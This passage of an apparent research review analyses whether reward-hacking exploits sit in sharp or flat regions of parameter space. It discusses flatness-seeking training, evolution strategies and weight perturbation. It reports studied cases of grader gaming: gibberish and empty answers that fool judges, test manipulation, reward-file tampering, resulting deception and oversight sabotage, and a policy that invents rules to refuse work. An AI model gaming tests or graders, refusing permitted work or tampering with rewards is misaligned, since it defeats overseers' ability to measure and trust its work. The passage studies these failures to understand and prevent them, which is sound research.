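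Image models also find exploits differently, because training in these experiments follows the reward model's gradient back through the image, which shows directly which tiny changes would raise the score. A language model trained on sampled rollouts doesn't get this gradient and has to produce an exploit before it can learn from it. Sharp exploits may therefore be much easier to reach in image training, and their importance there doesn't imply that they matter as much for language models.

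The evaluation is also limited because the other reward models are themselves proxies, and Kim and Sim describe their study with 17 human raters as too small to be conclusive.

### Slower change or a different destination

A method that favours flat regions might reduce hacking just by slowing the policy down. If the exploit then needs a thousand steps to take over but the run stops after 800, the delay will look like prevention. Earlier results make this a serious possibility, because Deng and colleagues apparently kept the exploit from reaching the halfway mark in all ten runs of one recipe just by more than halving the learning rate.

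Kim, Lee and Yoon (2026), in *Flat-RLVR*, derive a slowing effect for language models trained with GRPO and SAM. One training step changes the weights by approximately

α(g − ρMg / ‖g‖)

Here α is the learning rate, g is the ordinary GRPO gradient and ρ is the size of the SAM shift. The matrix M combines the gradients of the sampled outputs' log-probabilities, weighted by the outputs' advantages. Under the conditions of the analysis, the second term opposes the first, so outputs that are already probable become dominant more slowly.

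The coding results with SAM look much like those of slower training. Ordinary GRPO raised the share of problems that Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct solved in one attempt from 42.3% to 56.7%, but lowered the share solved at least once in 256 attempts from 91.5% to 85.6%. With SAM, the figures were 54.5% and 89.6%, both between those of the original model and the GRPO model. In mathematics, however, SAM left fewer previously solved problems unsolved than ordinary GRPO did (2.8% versus 6.3%) and produced more newly solved ones (6.3% versus 5.4%), which is hard to explain by slower training alone.

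These experiments rewarded correct answers and contained no deliberate exploit, but the theory also bears on reward hacking. Kim and colleagues show that SAM can keep common correct answers from crowding out rare ones. "Correct" here means that the grader gives full reward, so a rare exploit that earns full reward from a flawed grader also counts as correct. When honest solutions are common and the exploit is rare, training that favours flat regions could preserve an exploit that ordinary training might have eliminated.

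In the one-parameter policy, the exact gradient penalty slows the exploit's growth until p reaches 0.5 and speeds it up afterwards. If the exploit earns 1 more than honest work, any γ below about 5.2 only delays the takeover, while γ = 10 stops it at p ≈ 6%. The honest and exploiting ends of this landscape are equally flat, so a strong penalty keeps the policy honest by stopping it from crossing the steep region between them. Preventing an exploit this way would therefore not show whether the exploit itself is sharp.

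Some evidence counts against the simplest version of the slowing explanation. In the mathematics experiments, Ackermann and colleagues used a higher learning rate with gradient regularization (0.000005) than without it (0.000003). In the three repetitions on general instructions, gradient regularization also reached its best checkpoint sooner than the KL penalty, in one case after 8.5 minutes instead of 41.1. But the learning rate is a poor measure of how far a model's behaviour has moved, because their optimiser rescales each step and they limit the length of the gradient.

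They also found that strong gradient regularization could lower the proxy's Bradley–Terry loss below its value at the start of training, which neither a KL penalty nor resets did. If the policy were merely changing slowly, the loss should stay near its starting value, so this result counts in favour of their theory. However, the loss can also fall if the model's outputs become easier to tell apart. Subtracting the true reward's loss on the same pairs would help correct for this.

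Kim and Sim found similar results with images. They used a standard measure of the distance between sets of images to compare the trained model's images with the original model's. With the ReFL method, flat training reduced this distance from 76 to 49, as the slowing explanation predicts. With DRTune, the distance increased slightly, from 89 to 93, but the scores still improved.

To control for slower training, researchers could train an ordinary model at a lower learning rate for proportionally longer, then compare it with a regularized model at the same proxy reward and the same KL distance from the starting model. The extra training time matters because, in the idealised model of Moya and colleagues, gradient ascent follows almost the same path at every sufficiently small learning rate, so lowering the rate only postpones the exploit. Researchers would also need to continue the regularized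 runs, over many seeds, until their behaviour stops changing. If the exploit eventually dominates as often as in ordinary training, flat training only delayed it.

### Flat exploits

Even a method that reliably finds flat regions won't help if some exploits also occupy flat regions. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that gradient regularization could then cause reward hacking, and that a low gradient norm would be falsely reassuring. They did not see this in their experiments and don't know of any proxy with flat but wrong maxima.

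I think such maxima are probably common, at least for simple exploits, because the reward surface can flatten once a policy uses an exploit almost every time, as it does for the one-parameter policy. The excess Bradley–Terry loss will not reveal the problem either, because it measures whether the proxy can rank the policy's outputs against one another. If every output is the same exploit, both members of each pair have the same proxy reward and the same true reward, so the excess loss is zero even though every answer is wrong.

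Image classifiers provide a partial precedent. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) found a strong correlation (about 0.85) between flatness and how well resistance to adversarial images carried over to new data. But according to *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (2026), adversarial examples often lie in large, flat regions where the model is confidently wrong. So flatness can accompany better average performance without identifying the errors that an attacker or a training process would exploit.

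Sharpness may depend on the agent's skill as much as on the exploit. In the comments on *Greedy-Advantage-Aware RLHF*, one reader compared landing a plane on an aircraft carrier with ejecting safely over the sea. Landing is a sharp policy for a pilot who takes ten seconds to react, because any late mistake causes a crash, but a flat one for a pilot who reacts in a tenth of a second and has time to correct mistakes. In a separate exchange, the post's author expected seizing control of the reward to be extremely sharp even if the idea is simple, because a policy that gets only four of five necessary actions right would earn much less. But an agent that notices a failed action and repeats it can tolerate such errors, so we can't assume that exploits that are sharp for today's models will stay sharp.

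Another commenter, on *replacing rl w parameter based evolutionary strategies*, doubted that hacking is more brittle in general, because it isn't a separate category for the model or the reward function, and suggested measuring the reward around hacking solutions. Comparing hacking and honest policies this way requires policies that earn the same proxy reward, share a starting model and have similar layer scales. They should also be about equally random, because a difference in sharpness might otherwise only reflect a difference in randomness. *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites earlier work in which flat minima were characteristic of policies trained to act more randomly.

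Researchers could use gradient regularization to test whether an exploit is flat. They would start from a model that already exploits its grader but still gives honest answers often enough for training to reinforce them, then continue training with the regularization. If the exploit is a sharp peak and honest solutions of nearly equal reward are flatter, the model should drift back toward honest solutions. If it keeps exploiting the grader across many runs and several regularization strengths, the exploit is probably flat.

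## Moving the weights: exploits close to well-behaved models

Moving the weights of a well-behaved model and observing how the nearby models behave tests the shape of the region an exploit occupies more directly than training for flatness does. Researchers using this approach have found an exploit at the end of a level path from honest behaviour, and have found that many random variants of large pretrained models do better than the originals on particular tasks. There is much less evidence about exploits that score higher than honest work.

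### Walking along flat directions

Hessian Null Space Continuation, the method behind the boat-race walks mentioned earlier, moves a trained network's weights while keeping a chosen quantity almost constant. In the simplest version, that quantity is the network's output. Write f(x; θ) for the output on input x at weights θ, and θ₀ for the trained weights. Huang and colleagues measure the drift as

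L(θ) = ½ × the average over x of ‖f(x; θ) − f(x; θ₀)‖²

L is zero at the trained weights and can't go lower, so its slope there is also zero. A small shift of length s along a direction with curvature λ therefore raises L by about ½λs². The Hessian matrix describes these curvatures, and its null space is the set of directions with zero curvature. Trained networks typically have a few directions with high curvature and many with almost none.

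The method repeatedly takes a small step along the flat directions, then several gradient steps to bring L back down. It also has to recompute which directions are flat, because the curvature changes along the way. To steer the walk toward a goal, the method finds the direction that best serves the goal and multiplies that direction's component along each direction of curvature λ by 1/(1 + λ/μ), where μ is the cutoff for flatness. A component with λ = μ is halved, and one with λ = 100μ shrinks to about 1% of its size.

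These walks can change a network a great deal while changing its weights only slightly. In one image classifier, changing the weights by 1.3% left the internal representations less similar to the original's than an untrained network's are, though accuracy dropped by less than 1%. Other researchers had already found that low-loss paths, some of them straight, connect many separately trained networks.

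For a reinforcement-learning agent, the walk preserves reward instead of output. Huang and colleagues estimate the reward from recorded actions by multiplying each action's advantage by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, then averaging the results. They steer the walk to maximize the KL divergence between the original policy's action probabilities and the current one's.

### The boat race

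The boat race takes place on a five-by-five grid, where a square track surrounds a wall. Four tiles of the track have arrows that point clockwise. The proxy reward gives 3 points for entering an arrow tile clockwise and subtracts 1 point for every move. The true reward is net clockwise progress, which is zero for a boat that keeps stepping on and off one arrow tile.

The ten networks had 15,749 weights each. After 500,000 moves of training on the true reward, all ten circled the track and earned the maximum. Each walk then took 120 steps while holding the proxy reward roughly constant. Behaviour changed steadily on every walk, and the end points formed two clusters. The three networks that had adopted the exploit had changed the most.

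The walks depended on some deliberate exploration. The agent acted at random a quarter of the time during recording, and Huang and colleagues made new recordings every three steps. Without the random moves, the recordings would have contained little information about the exploit, because a boat that always circles never steps backwards.

Circling the track and exploiting earn the same proxy reward per move. The standard track is a ring of eight tiles with an arrow on every second one. Each arrow earns 3 points and each move costs 1, so a lap takes eight moves and earns 4 × 3 − 8 = 4 points. The exploit, stepping off an arrow tile and back on, takes two moves and earns 3 − 2 = 1 point. Both come to half a point per move. The rewards also come in the same order, so the tie holds even if later rewards count for less. From a corner, moving onto the next arrow tile earns a net 2 points, and the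 following move costs 1 point whether the boat goes on or turns back.

This limits what the experiment shows about narrow exploits. A path of constant proxy reward can connect honest behaviour to this exploit because both earn the same reward. The worry about extreme solutions concerns exploits that raise the proxy reward, and a method that holds that reward constant is poorly suited to finding them.

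Huang and colleagues trained on the true reward because a network trained on the proxy finds the exploit by itself, although they don't report how many runs they tried. The exploit and circling earn the same proxy reward, so something else must favour the exploit. One plausible reason is that the exploit requires the right move in only two positions, compared with eight for circling. When scores are equal, Watanabe's formula favours the broader region, but Huang and colleagues did not measure λ for either policy.

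Three successes in ten steered walks don't measure the exploit's volume, and the success rate could differ enormously from the exploit's share of the volume. Suppose only one of the roughly 15,700 flat directions leads to the exploit. A steered walk can find and follow that direction, whereas a random shift typically has only about 1/125 of its length along it. The number of successes would also change with the length of the walk, the size of the steps and the amount of exploration.

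In a control experiment on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, the walk changed the robot's gait without reducing its reward. Random shifts that changed the robot's actions by the same amount cut the reward by more than half, which shows how unusual the walk's directions are.

Paths that keep reward level can also lead to better behaviour. In another task, a simulated fly had to find the source of an odour. A walk along such a path led to a policy that followed the edge of the odour plume instead of sweeping back and forth across it. When the wind changed direction halfway through an episode, the new policy reached the source more than twice as often as the original. In both tasks, policies can behave differently and still earn similar reward, and whether the alternatives are harmful depends on what the reward leaves out.

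### Rewarding the whole neighbourhood

Evolution strategies, an older alternative to gradient-based reinforcement learning, build weight perturbations into training itself. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied the method to all the weights of language models with billions of parameters. In each round, they make 30 copies of the model, add different Gaussian noise to each copy's weights and score the copies' answers. They then move the model toward the copies that scored above average and away from the others. In symbols, the update is

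θ ← θ + (α/N) × Σ Zₙεₙ

where N is the number of copies, εₙ is the noise for copy n, Zₙ is its reward after subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, and α is the learning rate.

On average, this update follows the gradient of the mean reward across all the noisy copies, not the gradient of the model's own reward. A high but narrow peak adds little to that mean, so the method should favour broad regions, much as gradient regularisation does.

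How strongly it favours them depends on the number of directions in which the peak curves. Suppose the reward is a Gaussian peak with width w in each of k directions and is flat in all the others. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the average reward at the centre is the peak's height multiplied by

(1 + σ²/w²)^(−k/2)

If the peak is ten times as wide as the noise, it keeps 95% of its height with 10 curved directions but only 0.7% with 1,000. An exploit with 1,000 curved directions would need about 138 times the reward of an honest solution with 10 to look equally good. If both have 10, the one with the higher reward looks better.

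Nobody seems to have measured k for an exploit. For ordinary fine-tuning tasks, several recent papers cite evidence that a few directions account for most of the curvature. If that also holds for exploits, noise of this size would hardly penalise them.

In the one-parameter policy described earlier, noise with a standard deviation of 1 lowers the average reward of a fully learned exploit by less than 0.2% of what the exploit gains over honest work. Larger noise can even lead training toward the exploit by making it easier to find. If the policy starts with a 0.1% chance of using the exploit, noise with a standard deviation of 5 raises the average chance across noisy copies to nearly 10% and makes the slope toward the exploit about 30 times as steep.

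### Less hacking with evolution strategies

To test for reward hacking, Qiu and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions briefly, using a reward that depended only on the length of the answer. When they used GRPO with little or no KL penalty, the model learned in some runs to produce a few nonsensical symbols. A stronger penalty prevented this. They saw no hacking with evolution strategies, which they used without a KL penalty.

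The two methods had similar average rewards. Evolution strategies reached 0.919 with the larger noise setting, compared with 0.867 to 0.911 for the GRPO settings, so the lack of hacking doesn't simply reflect weak optimisation. But these averages leave out the runs that hacked, and Qiu and colleagues don't say how many runs this excluded. They report four runs at each of two noise settings, and no hacking in eight runs is compatible with a true hacking rate of up to about 31%.

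They suggest two explanations. The first is that a hacked solution usually lacks good solutions around it, so its noisy copies score badly. They acknowledge that they have no direct evidence yet for their idea that smoothing the reward surface accounts for the difference between the methods. The second is that GRPO samples each token at random, so it has many chances to find a single token that hacks the reward. Their noisy copies always choose the most probable token, so an exploit with a probability of 0.1% will not appear until the noise makes it the most probable choice.

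The second explanation is about how training discovers the exploit, and it would hold even if the exploit were perfectly flat. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations. A simple test would be to add noise to the weights of a model that has already learned to hack through GRPO and a model that answers briefly but properly, then compare how quickly their rewards fall.

The post *replacing rl w parameter based evolutionary strategies* describes the result as a couple of hacked examples instead of none. A commenter there objected that evolution strategies estimate the same gradient as ordinary reinforcement learning, so the tendency to hack should be similar. The poster replied that the method ends up in wider basins, but added that if one copy in a thousand found an exploit worth 100 points while the rest earned 1, the update would still move mostly toward the exploit. The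 commenter then accepted that substantial noise changes the objective and could favour wide basins, but still doubted that hacking is more brittle in general.

One copy that happens to find an exploit may not be enough to move the model to it. With 30 copies per round, an exploit that appears in one copy out of a thousand would turn up in about 3% of rounds, or about 30 times in 1,000 rounds. When one copy earns much more than the others, Qiu and colleagues' settings move the model only about 9% of the way toward it. If the exploit works only near that copy, the move doesn't raise the reward, and the next round's noise points elsewhere. If the reward starts to rise along the way, later rounds can keep moving the model toward the exploit. Basin volume matters more directly here than in GRPO because the noise samples weights at random.

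There is better evidence that evolution strategies produce robust policies in general. In *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (2017), walking policies for a simulated humanoid withstood changes to their weights significantly better when trained with evolution strategies than with policy gradients. This supports the first half of Qiu and colleagues' argument, that the method favors robust solutions, but doesn't show whether exploits lack robustness.

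### Long walks in flat directions

Evolution strategies also move the weights much farther than GRPO does. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with both methods on four tasks in sequence. After the first task, an arithmetic game, evolution strategies had moved the weights a distance of 87.28 and GRPO had moved them 1.00, although both methods reach similar accuracy on that task.

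Most of the extra distance comes from a random walk. In directions that don't affect the reward, the updates are noise, and the expected squared distance after T rounds is α²dT/N, where d is the number of weights and N is the number of copies. With α = 0.00075, 4 billion weights, 100 rounds and 30 copies, the distance is about 87, almost exactly what Hoy and colleagues measured. Accuracy stayed high along the straight line between the two final models, so the large distance between them doesn't mean a barrier separates them.

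Weight changes that leave the training reward flat can still do harm elsewhere. After training on all four tasks, accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies but rose to 78.3% with GRPO. Training on mathematics also shifted the model's answers to an unrelated reading task far more with evolution strategies than with GRPO. Qiu and colleagues had found that their method changed the model's outputs less than GRPO did, but Hoy and colleagues conclude that this advantage is not universal. A method that resists one-token exploits may still let behaviour drift in ways that don't change the reward, as in the boat race, where circling and exploiting earn the same reward.

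### Counting good models near a pretrained one

Random perturbations can also provide an estimate of volume. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, define solution density as the probability that random noise improves a model's score by at least a margin m:

δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m]

Here s is the score on a task and ε is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 for each weight. This is the basin volume measured under this Gaussian, where the basin is the set of models that score at least this well.

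Copies that match or beat the original are denser around larger models. Gan and Isola made 500 copies of each of several Qwen2.5 models, adding random noise to the weights. On school mathematics problems, the share of copies that did at least as well as the original rose from 0% for the model with 0.5 billion parameters to 64% for the one with 32 billion. On the arithmetic game Countdown, it rose from 8% to 60%. The copies were mostly specialists, better at one task and worse at others. A vote among the best 50 of 5,000 copies often matched GRPO at equal training compute.

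Some of these gains came from formatting. With a 3-billion-parameter model on the mathematics problems, 19.0 percentage points of the final accuracy came from problems that the original model had answered correctly but in a form the checker rejected. Another 12.3 points came from problems it had got wrong. The format changes are not exploits here, because the answers are correct, but they show that small random changes to the weights can raise a score by putting answers in a form the checker accepts, without any improvement in mathematics.

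The gains may also reflect the model's output probabilities more than the layout of its weights. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) left the weights unchanged, added noise to the scores a model uses to choose each token, and got the full gain. Perturbing a single block of layers produced much of the gain. If a language model already gives good answers a fair probability, many kinds of noise will lead it to produce them. The same could be true of mild exploits, which many models already produce occasionally.

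Nobody appears to have counted exploits in this way. Gan and Isola's definition would only need to count copies with high proxy reward and low true reward, instead of copies that improve on a benchmark. Their results give some reason to expect mild exploits to be fairly dense around large models, since a change of style or format can be enough to produce one. They give no such reason for exploits that need a long sequence of actions the model almost never starts. Counting also can't measure very small volumes. If none of 5,000 copies showed the exploit, its share could still be up to about 0.06%, and the count couldn't distinguish a share of 10^−6 from one of 10^−40.

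Even an accurate density would poorly predict where GRPO goes. For a model with 4 billion weights, Gan and Isola's noise has a typical length of about 316, while GRPO moved the weights a distance of 1.00 in Hoy and colleagues' first task. But the noise typically moves the weights only 0.005 along any one fixed direction, so it would have to be 200 standard deviations out to match GRPO's movement along its own direction. Sampling this noise finds good models because many different shifts work. An exploit that depends on one particular shift could occupy almost no volume in this neighbourhood and still lie a short distance along the gradient.

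### Why general misalignment is easier to learn

One comparison of stability involves bad behaviour, although not reward hacking. When developers fine-tune a language model on harmful examples from one field, such as bad medical advice, the model often becomes malicious in unrelated conversations too, which is known as emergent misalignment. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) asked why training tends to produce this general solution rather than the narrow one of giving bad advice only about medicine.

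They first had to produce a narrow model, which was surprisingly hard. After ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples, the model gave bad medical advice about 60% of the time and misaligned answers to general questions about 40% of the time. Mixing in good advice from other fields did not separate the two behaviours, but adding a KL penalty on changes to the model's answers outside medicine did. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions.

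For the stability test, they added noise to the small set of weights that fine-tuning had trained. If x is such a set of weights and y is random noise at right angles to it, the perturbed weights are

x′ = √(1 − ε²)x + εy

At ε = 0 nothing changes, and as ε grows, noise replaces more of what the model learned. At any noise level, the loss on the medical examples rose more for the narrow solution than for the general one. This held for a single vector added to the model's internal activations and for two sizes of low-rank adapter. The general solution also reached a lower loss with smaller weights. When Turner, Soligo and colleagues removed the KL penalty and continued training, the narrow models became generally misaligned.

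A model that is malicious everywhere fits medical examples better than one that is malicious only on medical questions. The discussion below the post suggests this may be because the narrow model has to distinguish medical questions from others, and any uncertainty raises its loss. The general model doesn't need to make that distinction. Suppose it gives the bad answer a probability of 90%, for a loss of 0.105. A narrow model that assigns a 95% probability to the question being medical might give the bad answer about 85.5%, for a loss of 0.157.

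The same reasoning could apply to exploits. A policy that always hard-codes the answer doesn't have to predict when honest work will fail, so it might be flatter and easier to learn than one that cheats selectively. But Turner, Soligo and colleagues studied misalignment learned from written examples of the bad behaviour. Their models never had to discover an exploit, and no grader rewarded one. The general solution also scored better in their experiments, so its stability doesn't show that breadth alone would have been enough.

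Later results on emergent misalignment are mixed. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to look for other solutions and found no strong runs that were better aligned in general at a similar or lower training loss. This fits the idea that training tends to find the general solution. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), by contrast, concludes that the phenomenon is considerably more brittle than earlier work implied and may partly reflect superficial features of the data, such as response length. A solution can be robust to noise in its weights even if training on different examples doesn't produce it.

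## Extreme exploits: what direct search finds and what training reaches

The best evidence for the narrow view comes from searching directly for outputs that a grader scores highly. These searches find nonsense that scores far above any sensible answer, while ordinary training often ends without producing anything like it. It is less clear why training misses this behaviour. The behaviour might occupy a tiny region of parameter space, or the starting model might almost never try it.

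### The search-training gap

The size of this difference is

gap = R_search − R_train

where R_search is the highest average proxy reward that direct search finds on a set of tasks, and R_train is the average that ordinary training reaches on the same tasks.

A longer search can widen the gap between the reward that search finds and the reward that training reaches, and a longer training run can close it. Search is also easier, because it can pick a different output for every task, while training has to produce every output with one set of weights. With a pass-or-fail grader, the gap can only be small once honest work usually passes.

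Most of these searches look through outputs, not weights, so they don't measure an exploit's volume in parameter space.

### Best-of-n sampling

In best-of-n sampling, the simplest direct search, a model writes n answers and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) compared this with reinforcement learning. A large reward model stood in for the true reward, and smaller ones trained on its preferences served as proxies. With both methods, the true reward rose at first and later fell while the proxy reward kept rising.

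They fitted a formula for the true reward R to each method:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and α and β are constants fitted separately for each method.

Best-of-n stays close to the starting model. Its KL divergence from that model is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for 1,000 samples and 10.0 for 60,000, the largest search that Gao and colleagues ran. Reinforcement learning moved much farther for the same gain. At equal proxy reward, the two methods had fairly similar true rewards, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

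This comparison gives no evidence that search finds exploits that training misses. But it is a weak test for extreme exploits, because best-of-n can only choose among answers the starting model writes, and 60,000 samples would almost certainly miss an exploit that appears once in a billion answers. Gao and colleagues also thought their models were too weak to actively manipulate the proxy.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, calculated how far optimisation against a learned proxy can usefully go. In their model, the gain in true reward is at most

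σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

- σ is the spread of true reward among possible answers.
- K is the KL divergence allowed from the starting model.
- M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy.
- p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1%, the limit stops rising at K ≈ 8.7. Optimising further can still raise the proxy reward, but not this limit on the true reward. The formula doesn't predict which exploits training would find beyond that point. The experiments used best-of-n and a related reweighting of outputs, not reinforcement learning.

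### High-scoring gibberish

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, found much more extreme outputs. They searched for outputs that scored highly on a reward model that had ranked first on a public benchmark. The model gave GPT-5's answers an average score of 17.5 and random strings of tokens −3.4. The gibberish found by the search averaged 43.8, and all 800 tested outputs scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same question.

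The search used reinforcement learning. A language model wrote a response, a fixed mapping replaced each token with another, and the reward model scored the resulting gibberish. GRPO then updated the language model in the usual way, but without a KL penalty. Before training, the scrambled responses had an average reward of −18.2, and only 1.1% of them scored higher than the GPT-5 answers.

The scramble matters because an ordinary model would almost never write such text. If it gave each token of a 2,048-token gibberish response a probability of one in 10,000, the probability of that exact response would be 10^−8192. Even if 10^8000 other responses were equally good and equally likely, their combined probability would be only 10^−192, and no practical amount of sampling would find one.

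With the tokens scrambled, the model's usual output was gibberish from the start, and GRPO could improve that gibberish step by step. Scrambling roughly amounts to relabelling the network's outputs, so it changed the network's starting behaviour but hardly changed the set of behaviours the network could learn. This suggests that gradient training can reach an extreme exploit from a suitable starting point, even if it would never reach it from the usual one.

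Zhang and colleagues don't report a control with the same training but no scramble, so their results give a value for R_search but none for R_train. It would also help to know whether a KL penalty stops the search.

Another version of the attack found an exploit that was sensitive to changes in the output. Cutting its responses from 2,048 tokens to 1,792 lowered the average reward from above 30 to about 7, well below that of the GPT-5 answers. Training still found the exploit and produced it reliably, so a behaviour can depend on a precise output without being hard for training to find.

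### Judges that accept empty answers

In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) ran both a search and ordinary training against judge models. For the search, they had models propose likely continuations of up to seven tokens and kept those that a judge accepted as a complete answer. In 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset, at least one of these strings fooled the judge on more than 90% of questions.

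These percentages overstate what a simple policy could earn. Against Llama-3.3-70B on MATH, a set of competition problems, the top-ranked string worked on 32.7% of questions, while at least one of the 936 strings worked on 99.85%. To reach the higher figure, a policy would have to learn which string to use for each question. The strings were also much less effective when Li and colleagues added them to the end of a wrong solution, fooling the Qwen and Gemma judges at most 23% of the time.

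Li and colleagues argue that a policy could plausibly write such strings unprompted, because the models that proposed the strings gave them perplexities between 1 and 100. A perplexity of 100 means each token had a typical probability of 1%. At that perplexity, a seven-token string has a probability of 10^−14, far too low for an ordinary run to sample. A two-token string with a perplexity of 10 has a probability of 1% and would appear almost at once. The range therefore includes exploits that training will find and some that it won't.

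They then trained a small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, without showing it any of the strings. Each run produced 8,000 answers, and they counted a run as collapsed if the judge accepted at least 200 wrong ones. The table compares search on MATH with training for three judges:

| Judge | Questions on which a searched string worked | Runs that collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 100% | 5 of 10 |
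| Omni-Judge | 99.4% | None |
| General-verifier | 0% | 5 of 5 |

Omni-Judge shows the clearest gap between what direct search finds and what training reaches. Most of the strings that fool it imitate the hidden formatting of a chat, and the policy never wrote such text while Omni-Judge was grading it. The policy was capable of it, because it did write text of this kind in some runs against Qwen3-30B.

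With General-verifier, by contrast, the strings, which came from searches on other models, never worked on MATH, but training found another weakness in every run. When the policy left out the answer, the verifier generated one in its own reasoning and approved it. Ten attacks written for this verifier's own prompt format fooled it on 32% of 100 MATH questions. A failed search may therefore mean only that it tried the wrong attacks.

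Chance also had a large effect. On GSM8K, 3 of 10 runs against the Qwen3-30B judge collapsed. The judge accepted 5,629 wrong answers in the worst run, compared with a median of 86. Across both datasets, 88% of the wrong answers it accepted were empty. A model can easily produce an empty answer by accident because it is so short.

Ordinary training had found similar exploits before. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) began the study in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* after one of their training runs collapsed. The policy had stopped solving problems and wrote only short opening phrases, which the judge kept accepting, though another of their runs didn't collapse.

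### Longer training against better judges

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies against judges that reason before giving a score from 0 to 9. The policies' scores from a stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, rose slowly for the first several hundred steps, then sharply after roughly 700 to 1,000 steps.

In all of the more than 100 answers that Liu and colleagues inspected, the Llama-3.1-8B policy refused the request, invented a rule that forbade it, and praised its own refusal. This learned strategy also fooled GPT-4.1, a judge not used in training, on a public benchmark. In creative writing, the policy scored 89.6%, just below OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%.

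This exploit is readable, but it counts as extreme because it is far from ordinary behaviour and scores near the maximum. The policies eventually earned almost the highest possible reward from the judges that trained them, so there is almost no gap between the reward that search could find and the reward that training reached. With a batch size of 1,024, 700 steps include at least 700,000 attempts. If Liu and colleagues had stopped after 500 steps, their results would have looked like evidence that training doesn't reach such exploits.

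Policies that started from Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B did not do as well on the public benchmark, which Liu and colleagues suspect is due to differences between the starting models. Training sometimes finds milder exploits. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a policy that had to predict the results of an agent's actions learned to add remarks about how complete its answers were, which raised its scores from a judge.

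### From mild exploits to tampering

Strings that fool a judge get extreme scores but require no planning. Rewriting the reward is closer to the extreme solutions people worry about. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues tested whether milder exploits can lead to it by training language-model assistants on a curriculum of increasingly exploitable tasks. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes these tasks as ranging from simple specification gaming to manipulation of the reward channel. In a small number of trials, the models changed files that defined their reward.

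*Alignment Tampering* (2026) points out that the actual training didn't use those files, so the experiment measured how often models try to tamper, not what happens when tampering is rewarded. If tampering were rewarded, even a low rate of attempts could matter, because a long run would probably include a few that training could amplify.

Denison and colleagues' result supports the idea that training on easier exploits can make a harder one more likely. It doesn't measure how much of parameter space tampering occupies.

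In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported on reward hacking in production coding environments. They described the exploits to the model, either in the system prompt or in synthetic documents it was trained on first. During reinforcement learning, the model began using them. One exploit ended the test program early with a success signal, another returned an object that counted as equal to any expected answer, and a third changed how the test software reported failures.

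Although the training was meant to teach the models to program, they also developed misaligned reasoning behind final answers that looked safe. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a similar spread in o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. The training grader did not detect when the model modified the tests, and by the end of training the model hacked about 80% of the time. On separate evaluations, it became more deceptive about its tool use and more likely to sabotage oversight. Both behaviours became less common in a comparison run with a stricter grader.

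Telling a model that reward hacking is acceptable may not stop hacking from leading to broader misalignment. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tried this with about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented hacking as compatible with good behaviour, but broader misalignment still followed once the model learned to hack.

These results make it risky to treat mild and extreme exploits as separate, because training that rewards only a mild exploit can raise the probability of worse behaviour that no one rewarded. But none of the studies shows that the worse behaviour becomes dominant, or that models seize control of whatever computes their reward.

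### How knowledge changes the starting point

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, applied MacDiarmid and colleagues' two methods to four openly available models. After 500 steps of GRPO, all four had learned to hack, even when their knowledge of the exploits came only from documents and the prompt didn't mention hacking. Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B mostly ended the tests early, while Qwen2.5-Coder-14B mostly changed the test reports. When the knowledge came from the prompt, forbidding the exploits delayed and reduced hacking but didn't stop it.

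This suggests that knowing about an exploit can be enough for a model to find it during training. But Hu and colleagues don't give hacking rates for models trained without the documents, so it's unclear how much of the hacking the documents caused.

Another of their experiments left the weights unchanged and gave untrained coding agents examples of code that the hacking models had written for other tasks. With three examples from the Qwen model, Claude Opus 4.7 hacked in 51.5% of its submissions, and with ten it hacked in 84.9%. Examples from models that had received only the documents, or only the reinforcement learning, led to almost no hacking. Since the weights stayed the same, the size of a region in parameter space can't explain the change. A model may be able to use an exploit well but almost never try it until something in its context suggests it.

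Training a model to avoid an exploit may not give lasting protection either. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) taught gpt-oss-20b a set of rules that included never gaming an evaluation, then trained it in coding environments that rewarded hacking. The models with the rules still learned to hack, as did the original model, whose hacking rate on one set of impossible tasks rose from 3% to 38%.

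In a related experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded models for answering harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems. After 60 steps, the original model gave harmful answers to 82% of new requests of this kind, compared with 60% for the models with the rules. After 120 steps, the rates were about the same. The reward deliberately favoured harmful answers, so this wasn't an exploit of a faulty grader, but it shows that an initial tendency to refuse can delay a rewarded behaviour without preventing it.

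### Small regions or untried behaviour

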